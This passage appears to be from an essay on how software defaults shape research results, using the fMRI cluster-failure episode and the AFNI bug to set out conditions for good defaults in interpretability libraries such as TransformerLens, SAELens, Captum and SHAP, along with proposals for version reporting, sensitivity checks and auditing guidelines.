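Choosing tools freely could also make things worse. Stanford's *Big problems for common fMRI thresholding methods* (2015) describes a growing number of papers in which researchers did most of the analysis in FSL or SPM, then switched to AFNI's program for the final correction. That program was more lenient, so more results counted as significant.

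### The bug, the correction and what changed

Part of AFNI's leniency came from a bug that had been in the program for 15 years. The program simulated noise to estimate how large a cluster could arise by chance, but it handled the edges of the simulated volume badly and set the minimum size for a significant cluster slightly too low. Eklund and colleagues found the bug during their tests, and AFNI's developers fixed it in May 2015.

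The two teams disagree about how much the bug mattered. Eklund and colleagues wrote that AFNI had particularly high error rates, largely because of the bug. Cox and colleagues reran some of the analyses with the old and new versions and found that the bug had added at most 1–2 percentage points to the error rate at a threshold of .001 and 3–5 at .01. Their comparison is the more direct evidence. But AFNI's public log labelled the fix "MINOR", and a user who read only that label would not have guessed that the fix could change which findings were significant.

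Eklund and colleagues also had to correct their own paper. They had written in its opening summary that the results cast doubt on some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the entire literature. According to Nichols, the journal at first refused a correction because it concerned interpretation, not fact. It then published *Correction for Eklund et al., Cluster failure* (2016), which replaced that sentence with a milder one.

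Nichols estimated the number of affected papers by multiplying the shares that contained original data, corrected for multiple tests, used clusters and had a threshold of .01 or looser:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

He describes the estimate as rough. The same figures suggest that about 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests, so the unsuitable threshold wasn't the most common problem. In a follow-up, *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) put the number of studies with the worst setting at about 2,500 out of 23,000. They add that an affected study isn't necessarily wrong, since a large cluster with a p-value far below .05 could survive a better analysis.

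Flandin and Friston argue in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the method fails only with a loose threshold, and that this was already well known. Specialists may have known, but more than three quarters of the FSL studies in Nichols' sample used a threshold of .01 or looser, which weakens that defence.

Eklund and colleagues tested the defaults on images they had resampled to 2 mm voxels, which is itself a default setting. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) point out in a commentary, also titled *Cluster failure*, that the results depend heavily on this choice.

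By January 2017, AFNI's developers had added the mixed noise curve, which greatly reduced the error rate, and a permutation method that brought it close to 5%. By then all three packages supported permutation tests, and BrainVoyager, a fourth, added them in July 2017. But the version of FSL that Eklund and colleagues used for their 2018 follow-up still had .01 as its default.

Practice improved as well. An earlier survey had found that 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction for multiple tests. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* reports that 95.6% of 388 papers from 2017 used one. The paper by Eklund and colleagues can't be the only cause of this improvement, since many of the 2017 studies must have been under way before it appeared.

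### Four conditions for a good default

The first condition is that a default rests on a test or a proof. Saunderson's team tested the available condensers before deciding to make their own. In fMRI, developers had mostly validated their methods on simulated noise, which lacked the slowly fading correlations of real scans. Eklund and colleagues could run a proper test only because other researchers had shared their data.

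A test also has to match the user's case. The ten-voxel rule came from simulations, but it stopped working when people applied it to smaller voxels. For interpretability software, this means testing on models and data similar to the user's, and for the same purpose.

Third, the developers need to record the reason for the default, so that people can notice when that reason no longer applies. If the documentation had said that .01 relied on a limit proposed in 1999, a reader of the later work would have known which setting to question. A default can still be useful without an explanation, just as an operator could benefit from the quartz plate without knowing why it was there.

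Finally, when developers change a default, they have to tell users which results could differ. Otherwise a researcher who repeats an old analysis with a new version may blame the data for a difference that came from the software.

Few defaults in interpretability libraries meet all four conditions.

| Default | Support | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weight processing in HookedTransformer | Algebra shows that next-token probabilities stay the same | SAEs trained on raw activations may not fit |
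| Noise of three standard deviations | One standard deviation was too little in GPT-2 XL | Researchers copy it to other models |
| Denoising in TransformerLens' patching functions | It suits a search for components that restore a behaviour | It can miss components that only work together |
| Zero baseline in Captum | It suits data in which zero means absence | Captum doesn't return the completeness error unless asked |
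| k = 100 in SAELens | The training guide gives no reason | Tests on two language models suggest about 200 |
| JumpReLU bandwidth in SAELens 6 | The maintainers report more responsive training | Old code that never set it now trains differently |
| The "auto" option in SHAP | It mostly names what the library already did | The release notes list it under "Other Changes" |

Most of these defaults have some justification, but it often covers only some of the cases where the default is used. This is to be expected, because a developer can test only a few of the models a default applies to. The best announcement of a change is TransformerLens' guide to version 3, which gives the reasons for the new loader and shows how to restore the old weight processing.

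### Required arguments and warnings

Making an argument required is the simplest way to show users that there is a choice. It takes developers almost no work, but it forces beginners to make a decision they may not understand. The fMRI figures suggest that this is worthwhile when the right value depends on the user's data, as it does for the baseline in integrated gradients, because a default would give many people the same wrong value. A default will probably lead to better choices when developers know a value that suits nearly everyone.

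A required argument works better with guidance next to it. For a baseline, the documentation could prompt users to check what zero means after preprocessing and give one example each for images, tables and text. Without this guidance, users may copy the first value they find, which would make their errors correlated again.

Warnings let beginners start with a default while telling them about its limits. They work best if they appear while a mistake can still change the result. Users normally don't see SHAP's message about sampled background data, and SAELens labels L1 SAEs as legacy only after the sample code that trains one.

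The new loader in TransformerLens warns users who type "gpt2" instead of the full name "openai-community/gpt2", although both load the same model. As of June 2026, the library's function for direct logit attribution gives no warning when it runs on unprocessed weights and returns wrong scores. A warning there would be more useful, although people would learn to ignore all warnings if there were too many.

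### Saved settings and version numbers

A saved configuration file records the settings without any effort from the user. SAELens stores one, cfg.json, with each shared SAE, so researchers can look up the sparsity level, learning rate and training text.

The maintainers' advice to start new training runs from such a file spreads tested settings but can also spread untested ones. If ten groups copy the file of one popular SAE, any mistake in it will carry over into all their results. The file doesn't show which values its maker chose deliberately and which came from the library, so a reader could mistake an untouched default for an expert's decision.

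Libraries could fix this by also saving the version number and a list of the settings the user changed. A program can produce the list by comparing the configuration with the defaults for that version. If the list contained only the learning rate and the dictionary width, a reader would know that k = 100 was the library's default.

Version numbers matter even when a study reports its settings, because the same settings can give different results after a bug fix. The Stanford comment makes this point about AFNI, where nobody can tell whether the bug affected a paper unless the paper names the version. Reporting the version takes one line. For TransformerLens 3, that line also has to include the loader, since the two loaders have opposite defaults.

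These records let someone else check later whether a setting was right, although the records alone don't show it. They could have made the fMRI correction much more precise. Nichols had to estimate the number of affected papers from surveys because most researchers had shared neither their data nor their full statistical maps. With complete records, he could have listed the studies and rerun them.

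### Checking whether the setting matters

A sensitivity check repeats the analysis with other reasonable settings. Unlike a saved file, it shows whether the finding depends on the defaults. With seven settings and three options for each, few researchers can run all 2,187 combinations, but changing one setting at a time takes only 15 runs, one with the defaults and one for each of the 14 alternatives.

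Changing one setting at a time misses effects that appear only when two settings change together. For patching and feature attribution, researchers often have enough compute to also test combinations of the two or three most important settings. For SAEs, each new value of k takes hours of training, so developers are better placed to run the check once and publish the results with the default.

A check also needs a rule for what counts as a stable finding. One option is to require a minimum share of specifications to agree, as in the August 2026 preprint, but for most research papers, listing the settings that changed the conclusion would be enough.

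Developers could make such checks easier by letting a function accept several values for a setting at once. A call with three baselines would return three sets of scores and a measure of how far they agree. Beginners would still have a default, and when they read the result, they would see that there was a choice.

### Guidelines for auditing

Developers of individual libraries can't decide what researchers have to report. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose that the field develop shared guidelines. The paper begins with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later showed that both were partly right and that they couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

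Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work at any time. Others would debate these posts, and advice that held up would become a guideline. One of their example guidelines is that auditors of an activation patching study should check that it used several sets of prompts and reported how much the results varied. They also suggest software that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it and alerts people following the claim if one of these fails.

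This last idea would suit defaults well. If a library's developers found that a default was wrong, the system could alert everyone whose results relied on it. It would need a record of which studies used that default, but the example guidelines in the main text don't include software versions or a list of unchanged settings. Reporting both would take authors very little work.

Guidelines can also become defaults. Lan and colleagues describe activation patching only as restoring clean activations in a corrupted run. An auditor who treated that description as the standard would expect denoising and might not ask whether noising gives a different circuit. The authors anticipate this sort of problem and want guidelines to set minimal requirements, stay open to revision and never serve as proof that a study is correct.

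Biology offers a precedent. A 2001 standard called MIAME lists the minimum information researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat it. A similar list for interpretability could start with the library version, the loader and every default that affects the main result. *Position* (2026) similarly calls on researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, and audits ten interpretability papers, including the one that introduced ACDC.

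The main requirement is people's time. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking published work brings little prestige, and they hope to reward it with public profiles that list a person's reviews and replications. They have not yet gathered users for the platform and plan to test the idea, possibly through surveys and workshops. A library can automatically save settings and version numbers without waiting for those tests.
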